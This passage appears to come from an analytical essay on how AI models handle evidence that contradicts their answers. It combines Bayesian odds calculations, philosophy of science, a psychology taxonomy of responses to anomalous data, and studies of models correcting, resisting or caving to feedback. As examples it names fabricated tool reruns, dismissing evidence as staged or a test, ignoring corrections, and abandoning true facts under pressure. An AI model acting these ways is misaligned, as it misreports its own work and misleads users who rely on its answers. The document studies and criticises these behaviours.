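More contradictions soon lower this confidence. The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. A confidence of 0.99 means odds of 99. Each tool that disagrees multiplies the odds by 0.05, if it works with probability 0.95 and fails independently of the others. The odds fall to 4.95 after one tool (a probability of 0.83), about 0.25 after two (0.20) and about 0.012 after three (about 0.01).

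For simplicity, these figures assume that a faulty tool always disagrees with a right answer and that the tools' faults are independent. But a tool that opens an old file may still return 4,318 if the supplier's later changes did not affect the total. If half of all faults leave the total unchanged, a single disagreement lowers the probability that the answer is right from 0.99 to 0.71 instead of 0.83. Dropping the assumption of independence has a much larger effect.

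### The figure the tool returns

Strevens's formula uses only the fact that the tool disagreed, not the number it gave. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that this idealization assumes far more than it seems to. The formula is exact only if the tool's particular result is equally likely whether the answer is right and the tool faulty or the answer is wrong. Strevens replied that he had meant to isolate the part of the evidence's effect that comes from ruling out the combination of *h* and *a*. That is a fair philosophical defense, but an assistant deciding what to believe needs to account for the whole effect.

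The invoice example shows how large the rest can be. In it, the answer starts with a probability of 0.9, the tool fails one time in twenty, and the tool returns one of three figures. The chances in the middle columns are invented for illustration.

| Tool returns | Chance if 4,318 is right | Chance if 4,318 is wrong | Answer's probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.90 |
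| 4,381 | 0.005 | 0.3 | 0.13 |
| 8,636 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.98 |

A total of zero suggests that the tool failed to read the file, which can happen whatever the right answer is, so the assistant's confidence should not change. A total of 4,381 is likely if the assistant swapped two digits, and it should lower confidence more than the formula implies. A total of 8,636 is twice the assistant's answer of 4,318. A tool that counted every row twice would return it if the answer were right, and few other correct totals would lead to it, so this contradiction supports the answer. Dorling describes a similar case in physics. An experiment on magnetism gave a result that was wrong by a factor of two, but physicists still counted it in the theory's favour because the result was very unlikely under rival theories.

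The kind of mistake a tool tends to make also matters. In the 1970s Richard Holt and John Clauser tested quantum theory against a group of rival theories by looking for correlations between pairs of particles. Holt did not find the correlations that quantum theory predicts, but Clauser did. Dorling imagines that both physicists put their trust in Holt's apparatus at 0.8 and in Clauser's at 0.5, and gave quantum theory a prior probability of 0.45. Holt's result would have lowered that probability to 0.14. Clauser's would then have raised it to 0.89, even allowing a one percent chance that his correlations were a fluke, and trust in Holt's apparatus would have dropped to about 0.07. This is because noise easily hides a correlation but seldom creates one. Similarly, a search that finds a corrected invoice is usually better evidence than one that finds nothing, because a poor search tool misses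 documents far more often than it makes them up.

### One excuse for all the evidence

Two programs that open the same file can both fail because of a fault in that file. Suppose each program fails one time in twenty, and half of those failures come from the file. If an answer starts with a probability of 0.99, its probability falls to 0.83 when the first program disagrees with it and to 0.72 when the second does too. If the programs failed independently, the second disagreement would lower it to 0.20.

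The extreme case is an explanation that can account for any evidence, such as "everything I am shown is staged", which some public chatbots have offered when users showed them real news. Suppose the assistant gives this explanation a prior of only 0.01, and that staged evidence would contradict its answer whether or not the answer was right. If the answer is right, *n* tools can all disagree with it either because someone staged the results, which has probability 0.01, or because nobody did and every tool failed, which has probability 0.99 × 0.05ⁿ. The second probability quickly becomes negligible as *n* grows, but the first stays at 0.01.

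| Tools that disagree | Answer, no staging considered | Answer, staging possible | Probability of staging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | almost 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

However many tools disagree with the answer, the odds on it never fall below 99 × 0.01, or 0.99, a probability of just under 0.50. A hundred contradictions together lower the odds no more than one contradiction from a tool that fails one time in a hundred. Meanwhile, the probability of staging rises from 0.01 to 0.50, although nobody has found any sign of it.

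By this point only two possibilities have much probability left: the answer is right and the evidence is staged, or the answer is wrong and the evidence is genuine. Both imply that the next document will also contradict the answer, so another contradiction can't favour either one. To tell them apart, the assistant needs evidence about whether the documents were staged, or evidence that a stager could not have altered, such as a mistake in its own addition.

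Suppose the assistant finds that the invoice for 4,381 carries the supplier's digital signature, which someone staging the evidence could forge only one time in twenty. The probability of the assistant's answer falls from 0.50 to about 0.05. The assistant could reply that the signature must be part of the staging too. If it means that the stager could certainly forge signatures, the signature is no longer evidence either way. But a stager who can forge signatures is less likely than one who only types up false documents, so this stronger claim should have started with a lower prior.

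The floor, the lowest probability to which contrary evidence can push the answer, depends heavily on the assistant's starting probabilities. If the answer starts at 0.9 instead of 0.99, the floor is about 0.08. If it starts at 0.99, the floor is about 0.09 when staging has a prior of 0.001 and about 0.83 when that prior is 0.05.

The right prior is hard to set. King (2026) remarks in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that nature is honest, in that the physical world does not set out to deceive an experimenter, while people in business, politics and cybersecurity may well deceive one another. An assistant deals with people, some of whom do test it with invented documents, so it shouldn't set the prior to zero. But someone testing whether a model corrects itself may well show it true evidence against a wrong answer, so a test doesn't imply that the evidence is false. If half of all tests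 use true evidence, a 0.01 chance of a test gives only a 0.005 chance of false evidence, and the floor drops from 0.50 to 0.33.

### Whether it is rational to protect a strong belief

The psychologist Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, uses Strevens's formula to argue that people who explain away evidence are not necessarily irrational. If they were much surer of their belief than of the assumptions that connect it to the evidence, then under probability theory they should blame the assumptions, whether or not they want to be right.

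His argument also depends on people's alternative explanations fitting the evidence well. Gershman proposes that people expect only a few of the possible explanations to be true, and expect a true explanation to make its consequences nearly certain. For someone with these expectations, a surprising result rules out every explanation that did not predict it. The remaining explanations look tailor-made only because the result ruled out the others. He therefore treats "ad hoc" as just a label for assumptions that were improbable beforehand and that fit the evidence closely.

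This account fits the invoice example quite well. The assumption that "the tool opened an old copy that adds up to exactly 4,381" fully explains the result but was unlikely before the tool ran. On this account, being ad hoc doesn't count against an assumption beyond its low prior probability, though Schindler and Lakatos would dispute that.

Gershman applies the same reasoning to conspiracy theories and to politicians who call the mainstream press "fake news". This accusation casts doubt on the whole source, much as the staging hypothesis does, without addressing any particular report. People who believe in a conspiracy may also suspect anyone who corrects them of belonging to it.

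In one experiment he describes, people played prospectors choosing between two mines, each of which gave gold or rocks. Some were told that a tycoon sometimes secretly replaced the contents with gold, and others that a bandit sometimes replaced them with rocks. People who know about the tycoon should learn more from rocks, since he never puts them there, and people who know about the bandit should learn more from gold. The participants' choices shifted in this direction, but they still generally learned more from good outcomes than from bad ones. So they took account of how the evidence could mislead them, but perhaps other factors also affected what they learned.

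Gershman acknowledges that motivated reasoning could explain many of the cases he discusses, and that whether people are rational in this way is still an open question. To answer it, researchers would have to measure people's priors, and how strongly they think each explanation predicts the evidence, before looking at how they update their beliefs.

### Where the numbers come from

Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, calls Dorling's calculation a homework problem in which one finds probabilities that lead to the conclusion scientists actually reached. In her view, it describes how an astronomer's beliefs fit together without showing that they were justified, and someone with the opposite beliefs would reach the opposite verdict. But swapping Dorling's priors of 0.9 and 0.6 is not enough to reverse the result. One would also have to disagree with him about how well the rival theories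 explain the moon, and beliefs about that need justification too.

Mayo also objects that a prior of 0.9 for Newton's theory leaves only 0.1 for all its rivals combined, including the ones nobody has thought of yet. This is less of a problem for an invoice, where every rival answer is another number. Someone with records of earlier invoices could count how often the assistant gets such sums right and how often the tool fails. No such count exists for most one-off questions, such as whether a surprising news report is true.

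Mayo herself proposes testing the auxiliary assumptions separately, and argues in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* that scientists regularly solve Duhem's problem this way. She distinguishes having positive grounds to blame an assumption from merely being unable to rule out that it is at fault. In her view, the moon's motion alone left astronomers unable to rule out that the assumption of negligible friction was at fault, but didn't give them the positive grounds needed to justify Dorling's probability of 0.003 for it.

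The philosophers Dorling and Mayo disagree about how astronomers handled conflicting results from the 1919 solar eclipse. The astronomers used two telescopes at Sobral in Brazil to measure how far the sun bends starlight. One result matched Einstein's prediction and the other matched Newton's. They rejected the Newtonian result because they thought the sun's heat had probably distorted a mirror. Dorling says they had no direct evidence of this at the time, but he thinks they were right anyway. Such a distortion would have shifted the stars from Einstein's positions towards Newton's, and nobody could think of a fault that would have done the reverse. Mayo says Arthur Eddington's case against the result rested on a detailed analysis of the data that implicated the mirror, and that nobody cared how strongly he believed in Einstein's theory.

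Mayo's distinction helps us judge how an assistant words its reply. If the assistant starts out 0.99 confident in its answer and one tool's result contradicts that answer, the probability that the tool failed is 0.84. This probability justifies saying "I think the tool may be wrong, and I'll check", but not "the tool must have read an old file", because the tool could have failed in other ways.

An assistant that reasons coherently about counterevidence can still keep a wrong answer if it was overconfident to begin with. Suppose it puts 0.99 on its sum but gets only 70 percent of such sums right. After the contradiction, it will conclude that its answer still has a probability of 0.83, when the right figure is 0.10. It handled the contradiction correctly, so an observer who looked only at that step would miss the mistake. To find it, the observer has to compare the assistant's stated confidence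 with its record on similar questions.

The assistant must also estimate the tool's reliability before it sees the result. If it decides only after seeing the result that the tool works half the time, the probability that its answer is right barely drops, from 0.99 to 0.98. It has then lowered its estimate of the tool's reliability because of the contradiction, and used that lower estimate to dismiss the contradiction.

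Explanations that nobody thought of before the evidence arrived are harder to handle, because Bayes's theorem requires a prior for every possibility. Gershman replies that a new assumption deserves attention only if it has appreciable probability given the belief it protects. That is sensible, but the assistant has to estimate this probability when it is already clear that the assumption would protect its answer.

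In the invoice example, if the tool fails one time in twenty, the probabilities of old files, skipped rows and all other faults can total only 0.05. An assistant that thinks of three separate faults and gives each a probability of 0.05 triples its estimate of the failure rate without learning anything about the tool. An answer that started with a probability of 0.9 then ends at 0.57 instead of 0.31. Thinking of a new fault can sometimes reveal that 0.05 was too low, but only with evidence about how often such faults happen.

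The same limit explains why a second excuse supports the answer less than the first. Suppose old files account for 0.03 of the 0.05 probability of a fault. The assistant blames an old file, opens it and finds that it is current. The other faults have a combined probability of 0.02, so the probability that its answer is right should fall from 0.31 to 0.16 before it blames the formula.

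## What people do with contrary data, and a classification for models

*The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition* (Chinn and Brewer, 1993) classifies how people respond to anomalous data, meaning observations that their theory cannot explain. Chinn and Brewer collected cases from the history of science, psychology experiments and school lessons, and sorted the responses into seven types. Only one type involves accepting the data and giving up a central part of the theory.

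Chinn and Brewer argue that scientists, other adults and schoolchildren all respond to contrary data in the same basic ways. They chose their cases to illustrate these responses, so the cases show that each response occurs but not how common it is.

### From ignoring the data to changing the theory

Someone who *ignores* data doesn't try to explain them away. In 1980, the physicist Luis Alvarez and his colleagues reported unusually high levels of the metal iridium in rock from the time of the dinosaurs' extinction, and concluded that a meteor or comet had struck the earth. At a later conference on mass extinctions, which Alvarez attended, the palaeontologists never mentioned iridium. It can be hard to tell why someone ignores data. A pupil called Maria read a text that used milk as an example to show that all food ultimately comes from green plants. She said the text was about how we get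 milk from cows. She may have skipped the new information, or read it too superficially to take it in.

Someone who *rejects* data gives a reason. Pupils who thought that a light bulb uses up current saw meters show the same current on both sides of the bulb, and one objected that "the apparatus is bust". In a chemistry course, 45 percent of the students whose correct results contradicted their expectations said the results were wrong. Nearly half of these students could give only a vague explanation or none.

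People also reject data as chance or fraud. The psychologist Gorman had people look for a hidden rule and warned them that results contradicting their guess had a 20 percent chance of being wrong. They often dismissed such results, apparently assuming that each one was wrong. An assistant whose tool fails one time in five could make the same mistake by citing the failure rate whenever the tool's output contradicts its answer.

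Still, people are often right to reject contrary data. The physicist Richard Muller estimated that scientists who dismiss every claim of a great discovery without examining it will be right 95 percent of the time.

Other people leave the data unexplained. Children of six or seven who believed that every block balances at its middle tried some blocks with lead hidden in one end. When these kept falling, the children declared them impossible to balance and stopped worrying about them. Chinn and Brewer call this *excluding* the data from the theory. Someone who *holds data in abeyance* accepts that the theory should explain them and expects it to do so one day. A student who read about experiments in quantum mechanics wrote "I'll tell you in 20 years" and refused to give up his belief that objects have definite properties even when nobody observes them.

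People can also explain the data and keep their theory. Some scientists agreed that Alvarez's iridium was there but *reinterpreted* it, suggesting that it had seeped down from the limestone above. One student read evidence against the meteor theory, wrote that it "further proves" the theory, and reported believing it more strongly than before.

A person who makes a *peripheral change* gives up or adds a less central belief. Galileo's telescope showed a mountainous moon, which contradicted the belief that the moon is a perfect sphere. One critic looked and accepted that the mountains were there, but suggested that a ball of clear crystal surrounded them, so the moon was still perfectly round. In one study, the share of pupils who agreed that fossils were "intentionally put on the Earth to confuse humans" rose from 1 to 7 percent after three weeks of lessons on evolution. Chinn and Brewer think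 that some creationist pupils adopted this idea to protect their belief.

The last type is *theory change*, and its frequency varies widely. In one study, 3 of 12 people who thought that an object's weight determines how much water it displaces switched to volume after seeing contrary results. In another, a lesson built around such results persuaded more than 70 percent of adolescents in a single session. Masnick, Klahr and Knowles note that contradictory results alone are often not enough to change what children or adults believe.

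### Tests of the scheme

In *Psychological Responses to Anomalous Data*, Chinn and Brewer (1992) counted responses in an experiment with 54 undergraduates. The students first read that a meteor had caused the extinction. Some read five pages of varied evidence for this, including a crater of the right size and age, and the others read only about the iridium. All the students then read a finding against the meteor theory, a rival theory that blamed volcanoes, and a second contrary finding. They rated how much they believed each finding and explained why.

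| Response to the contrary findings | After five pages of evidence | After iridium only |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 57% | 54% |
| Changed theory | 23% | 39% |
| Reinterpreted | 13% | 4% |
| Held in abeyance | 6% | 2% |
| Ignored or excluded | 0% | 0% |

By the end, students who had read five pages of evidence rated their belief in the meteor theory at 7.2 out of 10 on average and in the volcano theory at 4.3. The other students rated the volcano theory higher, at 6.1 compared with 4.5 for the meteor theory. This difference is roughly consistent with probability theory, because the first group had more reason to believe the meteor theory.

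Some of the rejections were reasonable too. One contrary finding came from a small laboratory model, which implied that a meteor would have darkened the earth for 18 months and killed everything. A student objected that the earth is "much too big and different" for a small rock in a laboratory to represent it. Chinn and Brewer's scheme puts this reply in the same category as "the apparatus is bust". The scheme classifies what people do with data, but not whether they have good reasons for it.

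Nobody ignored the findings, probably because the experimenters had asked everyone to rate and discuss them. A test that asks a model to comment on its tool's result would likewise hide any tendency to ignore such results.

Chinn and Brewer (1998) later tested all seven types in *An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science*. The results generally supported the scheme, but Chinn and Brewer added an eighth type, *professing uncertainty* about whether the data are valid. Research Outreach reports that the researcher Potvin combined several such schemes into one with 11 types, including being unaware of the contradiction and believing the theory less without giving it up.

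People seem more likely to change a theory when they notice that data contradict it. Mason (2000), in *Role of anomalous data and epistemological beliefs*, counted pupils as accepting data only if they rated the data as both valid and inconsistent with their own theory. Of the factors she studied, this kind of acceptance contributed most to theory change. A model could similarly accept the figure 4,381 without detecting that it contradicts 4,318.

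### *When Prophecy Fails* and its critics

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, is the most famous study of a failed belief. Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago, predicted that a flood would devastate North America on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. When neither came, she announced that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. According to the book, the committed believers kept their faith and began recruiting eagerly. Festinger used the case to support his theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that conflicting beliefs cause discomfort and that people change or add beliefs to reduce it.

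*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) compares the book with Festinger's newly unsealed papers. It reports that the group had been recruiting well before the predicted date of the flood and dissolved soon after it. The researchers also interfered. Martin's followers regarded Riecken, one of the researchers, as a spiritual authority. On the night the prophecy failed, he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain the failure, left the house, and came back saying that his doubts were gone. She wrote the message about the cancelled flood only after that. She might never have written it without him, and someone testing a model could prompt an excuse in much the same way.

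Kelly's conclusions are open to question. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief, in *Alarm Bells Went Off*, that Martin and her closest followers became more committed to UFOs after the prophecy failed, and that flaws in the study weaken dissonance theory less than Kelly thinks. Kelly also treats some ambiguous remarks as signs that the believers had backed down. For example, Charles Laughead, one of Martin's main supporters, later suggested that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted", which drops the claim about saucers but also preserves the prophecy by reinterpreting it.

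The theory has other problems. *When Replication Fails* discusses the largest attempt yet to repeat a standard type of dissonance experiment, which was run across many laboratories and failed. In these experiments, people argue for a view they don't hold, and researchers check whether the participants' own opinions shift. Even Kelly accepts that members of Martin's group kept a revised belief for a few days, so the case is an example of a rescue, but it is poor evidence that a failed prediction makes people believe more strongly.

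### Eleven responses a model can give

To judge a model's reply, an observer needs to know what the model did with the evidence and whether it had good grounds. The table below classifies replies in the invoice case, where the assistant answered 4,318 euros and the spreadsheet tool returned 4,381. The conditions in the third column apply the philosophers' criteria for a good rescue, mainly independent support and independent tests.

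| Response | Example | Legitimate if | Sign that it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uptake | "The total is 4,318 euros," with no word about the tool | The tool's figure has no bearing on the question, for example because it belongs to another invoice | The figure is for the same invoice, but neither the reply nor the reasoning trace deals with it |
| Fabricated observation | "I ran the tool again and got 4,318." | Never | The transcript shows no second run, or a different result |
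| Discrediting the source | "The spreadsheet tool is unreliable." | The tool has a record of such errors, or a check finds a fault | The assistant trusts the tool whenever it agrees, or skips an easy check |
| Changing the meaning | "I meant the total before the discount." | The request was ambiguous, or the assistant had already used this meaning | Earlier messages treat 4,318 as the amount to pay, or the new meaning doesn't fit the numbers |
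| Adding an exception | "The 63 euros for delivery don't count." | The office already had a rule that leaves out delivery | The invoice lists no such charge, or the assistant counts delivery on other invoices |
| Excuse about process | "I worked out 4,381 but swapped two digits when I wrote it down." | The reasoning trace shows 4,381 | The trace shows 4,318 throughout, or the assistant has no record and states a guess as fact |
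| Test or fiction | "This mismatch must be a test." | Something besides the mismatch points to a test | The assistant treats every new document as part of the test |
| Admission without change | "You're right, it's 4,381," followed by a payment of 4,318 | The payment had already gone out, and the assistant says so | The assistant goes on using 4,318 in later sums or actions |
| Suspending judgement | "The figures disagree, and I can't tell which is right." | The evidence is balanced, and the assistant has no way to settle it yet | The assistant skips an easy check, or pays 4,318 anyway |
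| Revising a side assumption | "The tool added correctly, but the file still has a 63-euro item that the supplier cancelled." | The supplier's records show the cancellation | The assistant still treats the file as correct for other purposes |
| Revising the answer | "I made a mistake. The total is 4,381 euros." | The evidence makes 4,381 more probable than 4,318 | The assistant has only the user's displeasure to go on, or switches back at the next objection |

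Most of these types correspond to categories in Chinn and Brewer's scheme. For example, discrediting the tool is a form of rejection, and suspending judgement covers both abeyance and professed uncertainty. But their scheme has no category for a fabricated observation, an excuse about process, or an admission that changes nothing.

An excuse about process is unusual because the assistant admits that its number is wrong but defends the work behind it. If it only swapped two digits while writing, the user can still trust its other sums, but if it added the rows wrongly, the user should check those sums too.

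Discrediting a source can be hard to distinguish from revising a side assumption. Saying "The spreadsheet tool is unreliable" lets the assistant disregard 4,381. In the reply about the cancelled item, the assistant accepts that 4,381 is the correct total for that file and accounts for every euro of the difference. That explanation also implies that anyone who uses the file to work out the month's spending will get a figure 63 euros too high. The excuse from earlier sections, that the tool read an old file, could be either. It revises a side assumption if the assistant says which version the tool read and what changed, but otherwise it mostly discredits the source.

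An observer should record whether the final answer was correct separately from the type of reply and its grounds, because a model can give a legitimate reply that is false or be right by luck with an unfounded one.

Confidence also needs to be recorded separately, because it can fall with almost any reply in the table. An assistant with strong enough grounds for its sum might reasonably keep 4,318 after one contradiction but lower its confidence from 0.99 to 0.83. Potvin lists this as weakening of belief.

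Replies often combine several types or move from one type to another, so an observer should classify every reply in the conversation, not just the last.

How openly the assistant disagrees also matters. The essay *I Defy the Data* argues that scientists discredit experimenters by innuendo because they have no accepted way to say that they are keeping a theory despite a contrary experiment. It recommends rejecting such results openly and making replication a priority. An assistant can easily do this by saying, "The tool returned 4,381, but I still think it's 4,318, because I added the rows twice. Please check before you pay." The user then knows about the conflict even if the assistant is wrong.

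### Where the human categories fit models badly

A person who has made an arithmetic mistake may remember how it happened, though such memories can be wrong. A model asked to explain an earlier answer works from the text in its context. If that text no longer includes the reasoning trace, or the model never wrote one, "I swapped two digits" is a guess based on the two numbers. The guess is plausible because the digits are in a different order, but the honest wording is "I may have swapped two digits".

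Some models also can't run the check that would settle the question. An assistant without access to the file can't look up its date, so it would be unfair to count the missing check against it, though it can still say what it would need to see. A transcript alone may not show whether an assistant was unable to run a check or suspiciously skipped it, so the observer needs to know which tools it had.

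Holding data in abeyance only makes sense if someone comes back to the data later. Trickett, Trafton and Schunn mention an argument that the physicist Michael Faraday did well by looking for confirmation early and disconfirmation late. Faraday had years to do this. An assistant that says "I'll look into the difference later" may never get the chance, since the conversation can end there and many assistants carry nothing over to the next one. Unless it leaves a note or gives the task to someone, the effect is the same as ignoring the tool.

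Models also have more reason than most people to suspect that evidence is fake. Chinn and Brewer knew of no psychology experiment in which people had dismissed the data as a hoax. They did find a classroom case in which a teacher balanced two balls of steel wool and heated one. The heated ball became heavier, and several students wrongly accused him of rigging the balance. Teachers presumably rarely cheat in demonstrations, but researchers routinely give models documents that contain false statements. A model can therefore reasonably suspect that a document was planted, although the evidence in a test may be true.

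Chinn and Brewer left some combinations out of their scheme because they found them psychologically implausible, such as rejecting the data but changing the theory anyway. A model that capitulates does something close to this when it drops a correct total after being asked "Are you sure?", because the question gives it no data to accept. People also give in to pressure, but Chinn and Brewer were studying responses to data. A classification for models has to include capitulation, which the table treats as the illegitimate form of revising the answer.

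Chinn and Brewer attribute much of people's resistance to contrary data to how entrenched their beliefs are. An entrenched belief has a lot of evidence behind it and helps explain many other things. An invoice total that an assistant worked out a minute ago has neither feature, so if the assistant defends it stubbornly, something other than entrenchment must be the reason.

The wording of a question can affect whether a model defends even a well-established fact against counterevidence. In *Epistemology of Language Models*, Kim and Thorne (2024) put together 1,709 observations that contradicted general facts, such as a shark living in a freshwater lake. When they asked GPT-4 for the best explanation, it kept the general fact and blamed special circumstances or a mistaken observation in about 80 percent of cases. When they asked it to revise either the general fact or a side assumption, it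 gave up the general fact in about 84 percent. Part of this reversal may come from the second task's awkward wording, which described the side assumption as the absence of special circumstances. Five people who did the second task protected the general facts more often than GPT-4 did, though two of them still gave up the fact at least half the time.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these percentages are weak evidence about current models. But the same model looked stubborn in one task and yielding in the other, even though the observations were the same. The eleven types are therefore safer for describing individual replies than for labeling a model as one that "discredits its sources" or "revises its answers", at least until someone has tested it on the same conflict presented in several ways.

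## Experiments in which a model's answer is challenged

The most direct experiment is to tell a model, truthfully, that its answer is wrong and let it try again. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Feedback Friction*, under conditions that should have made correction easy. A solver model attempted a problem. If it failed, a feedback model that had the correct answer commented on the attempt. The solver then tried again, with all its earlier attempts and the comments on them in its context, for up to ten rounds.

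### Ten rounds of correct feedback

Jiang and colleagues compared three grades of feedback:

- only the words "The answer is wrong!"
- an analysis of the mistake by the solver itself, which it writes in a separate step where it can see the right answer
- an analysis by GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model that sees the same information

The analyses were not supposed to reveal the answer, and a filter blanked it out if they did. For an invoice that was added up incorrectly, the best feedback might be "You added the first six rows correctly but skipped the seventh."

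The solvers were three of Meta's Llama models and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all far weaker than current models. Claude was tested with and without extended thinking, a setting in which it writes a longer reasoning trace before it answers. The solvers worked on nine tasks: competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), trivia (TriviaQA and PopQA), exam questions in many subjects (MMLU and MMLU Pro), graduate-level science (GPQA) and two kinds of long multiplication.

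The solvers typically improved quickly for two to four rounds and then slowed down. Jiang and colleagues compared their scores with a target accuracy, the score an ideal solver would reach by using all its feedback. After ten rounds with the best feedback, the best solvers were still 15 to 25 percentage points below the target on AIME and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gap there is about five to seven problems. Both versions of Claude became almost perfect at multiplying five-digit numbers, but no solver got more than 20 percent right on the other multiplication task, which used the rules of base-16 arithmetic.

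The solvers used much of the feedback. Llama 4 Maverick solved 73 percent of the AIME problems when given GPT-4.1 mini's analysis, 27 percentage points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

Jiang and colleagues then had another OpenAI model, o4-mini, sort the problems that the two versions of Claude never solved. It labelled a failure "feedback resistance" if the feedback was sound but Claude did not apply it. Most of the other failures came from faulty feedback. Two people checked a sample of 50 errors from each task and agreed with o4-mini 96 percent of the time.

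| Task | Resistance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Resistance, with extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 64.6% | 62.8% |
| TriviaQA | 72.4% | 71.7% |
| GPQA | 100% | 85.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 100% |

Some of these percentages probably rest on very few problems. For example, 85.7 percent is what six out of seven comes to.

### Why a wrong answer is not yet a rescue

The label "resistance" covers every failure to use sound feedback, not only arguing back. A solver is resistant if it defends its answer, ignores the feedback, or accepts that the answer is wrong and then makes a new mistake. Someone who can't do base-16 arithmetic, for example, will keep getting the wrong product, however willingly they accept correction. An observer who sees only ten wrong answers can't tell which of these happened.

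On MMLU's four-option questions, the solvers often returned to the same one or two options even after feedback had ruled them out. A solver that eliminated each rejected option would reach the correct answer by its fourth attempt at the latest.

Even this doesn't show that they were making excuses for those answers, because a solver can repeat an option without adding an excuse such as "the answer key must be wrong". Jiang and colleagues' categories don't separate replies that contain an excuse from those that don't, so their study is good evidence that models fail to correct themselves but weak evidence that they make excuses.

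One of their attempted remedies suggests that repetition was part of the problem. When they had a solver write 25 answers and discarded any it had already tried, its scores rose, though not to the target. Making the solver's word choice more random in each round helped very little.

They also looked for causes of this stubbornness and ruled out the obvious ones. Solvers were not noticeably more stubborn about well-known people and things, or about problems that needed more steps. Different solvers got stuck on different problems, so the questions were not the cause.

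Jiang and colleagues also found that, in long multiplication, a solver's confidence in its first attempt did not predict how much it later improved. This is more surprising, because Bayes's theorem implies that a more confident solver should be less likely to change its answer. But they measured confidence by the average probability the solver gave to each piece of text it wrote. That average partly reflects how predictable the wording was, so it may be a poor measure of how sure the solver was of the product. They acknowledge that they still don't know why the solvers resist.

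### Outside feedback compared with none

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, found that models responded much better to feedback. They took answers to 500 difficult requests from o3, an OpenAI model, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash plant errors in them. For example, it might swap a cause with its effect, or delete the condition that kept a database command from erasing every account. Planting four kinds of error produced 2,000 faulty answers. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, then revised these answers, with or without simulated user feedback about the error.

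Gemini 3 Flash, the larger model, fixed 95.6 percent of the errors with feedback and 86.3 percent without, a gain of about 9 percentage points. The smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 77.9 percent with feedback and 42.7 percent without, a gain of about 35 points. When the feedback came from real users' conversations, the gains were 19 points for Gemini and 27 for Qwen. These last two figures are less reliable, because human checkers agreed only weakly with the automated judge that decided whether a revision had addressed the feedback.

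The two studies are compatible. Jiang and colleagues' solvers had made the mistakes themselves, on problems that may have been too hard for them. In the newer study, the models were repairing o3's answers rather than their own. Gemini 3 Flash had inserted errors into those answers, and some of the feedback explained how to fix them. The high success rates show that models can use a correction, but not that they will use it against an answer they worked out themselves.

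Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that automated judges often fail to detect corrections. They took the cases in which Gemini 3 Flash fixed the error with feedback but not without it, and asked a stronger model which of the two revisions was better. The stronger model chose the corrected revision only 54.6 percent of the time. Researchers who rely on such a judge could easily conclude that feedback is useless.

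In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues reported that language models could not yet correct their own reasoning without outside help. Gemini 3 Flash's 86.3 percent without feedback suggests that models have become much better at finding errors unaided, at least in an answer that another model wrote. Errors in their own reasoning can be harder to find. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) cites a finding by Yin Li that stronger models correct a smaller share of their own errors than weaker ones do, because the errors they still make are deeper.

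### How models explain a mistake after learning the truth

Lee's own experiment made it easy for models to make excuses. Three students had written short answers to the exam question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" Lee showed the answers to six models and asked them to match the answers to a 17-year-old man, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man. The 17-year-old's answer is the most formal and abstract, and most of the models often attributed it to one of the older students. In 603 sessions, Lee then told the model who had written each answer and asked it to explain what had led to its original choices.

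Lee searched the explanations for wording in which the model blamed the text for being misleading or insisted that its reasoning had been sound. Only 4 of the 603 sessions contained such wording, and three of those came from DeepSeek V4.

In many of the 603 sessions, the model had matched all three answers correctly and so had no mistake to excuse. When Lee presented the answers without any background, 83 of 219 sessions were fully correct. If the same share held throughout, the four excuses came from about 370 sessions with a mistake, which is still only about 1 percent.

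Lee's search used fixed word patterns, so it would have missed excuses worded in unexpected ways. Some of the excuses it found may have been fair, since Lee chose texts whose style doesn't match their writers' ages. But the result counts against the idea that models usually respond to correction by openly making excuses. It applies best to cases like this one, in which the user states the truth plainly and the model had only an impression to go on. A model may be more defensive about a sum it has worked out step by step.

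Self-criticism was a poor sign of good judgement. DeepSeek V4 used the word "stereotype" or a related word in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more often than any other model, and began 108 of them by thanking the user. Without any background about the answers, it got only 23 percent of the matches right, when guessing would give 33 percent, and its average stated confidence was 88 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 94 percent right, with an average confidence of 67 percent.

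DeepSeek V4 started each session afresh and could not carry its explanation over to the next one, so this result doesn't show that it failed to learn from its mistakes. To test whether such an admission affects the model's later answers, a researcher would have to give it another matching task in the same conversation. Lee also used only three texts on one topic, so the percentages are weak evidence about other tasks.

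### Giving up a right answer

Models that accept true corrections this readily may also accept false ones. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) tested this with five facts that hardly anyone doubts: the earth is round, two plus two is four, evolution is real, astronauts landed on the moon, and Madrid is the capital of Spain. A user denied each fact and then kept up the pressure for 20 turns without offering specific evidence against it.

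Sokol and colleagues call their method Adversarial Dialogue Trees because the conversation can branch in different ways. The user may appeal to friendship, question how a language model can know anything, use the model's earlier concessions against it, or criticize the way it argues. The researchers tested eight models in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026, and every model gave in at least once.

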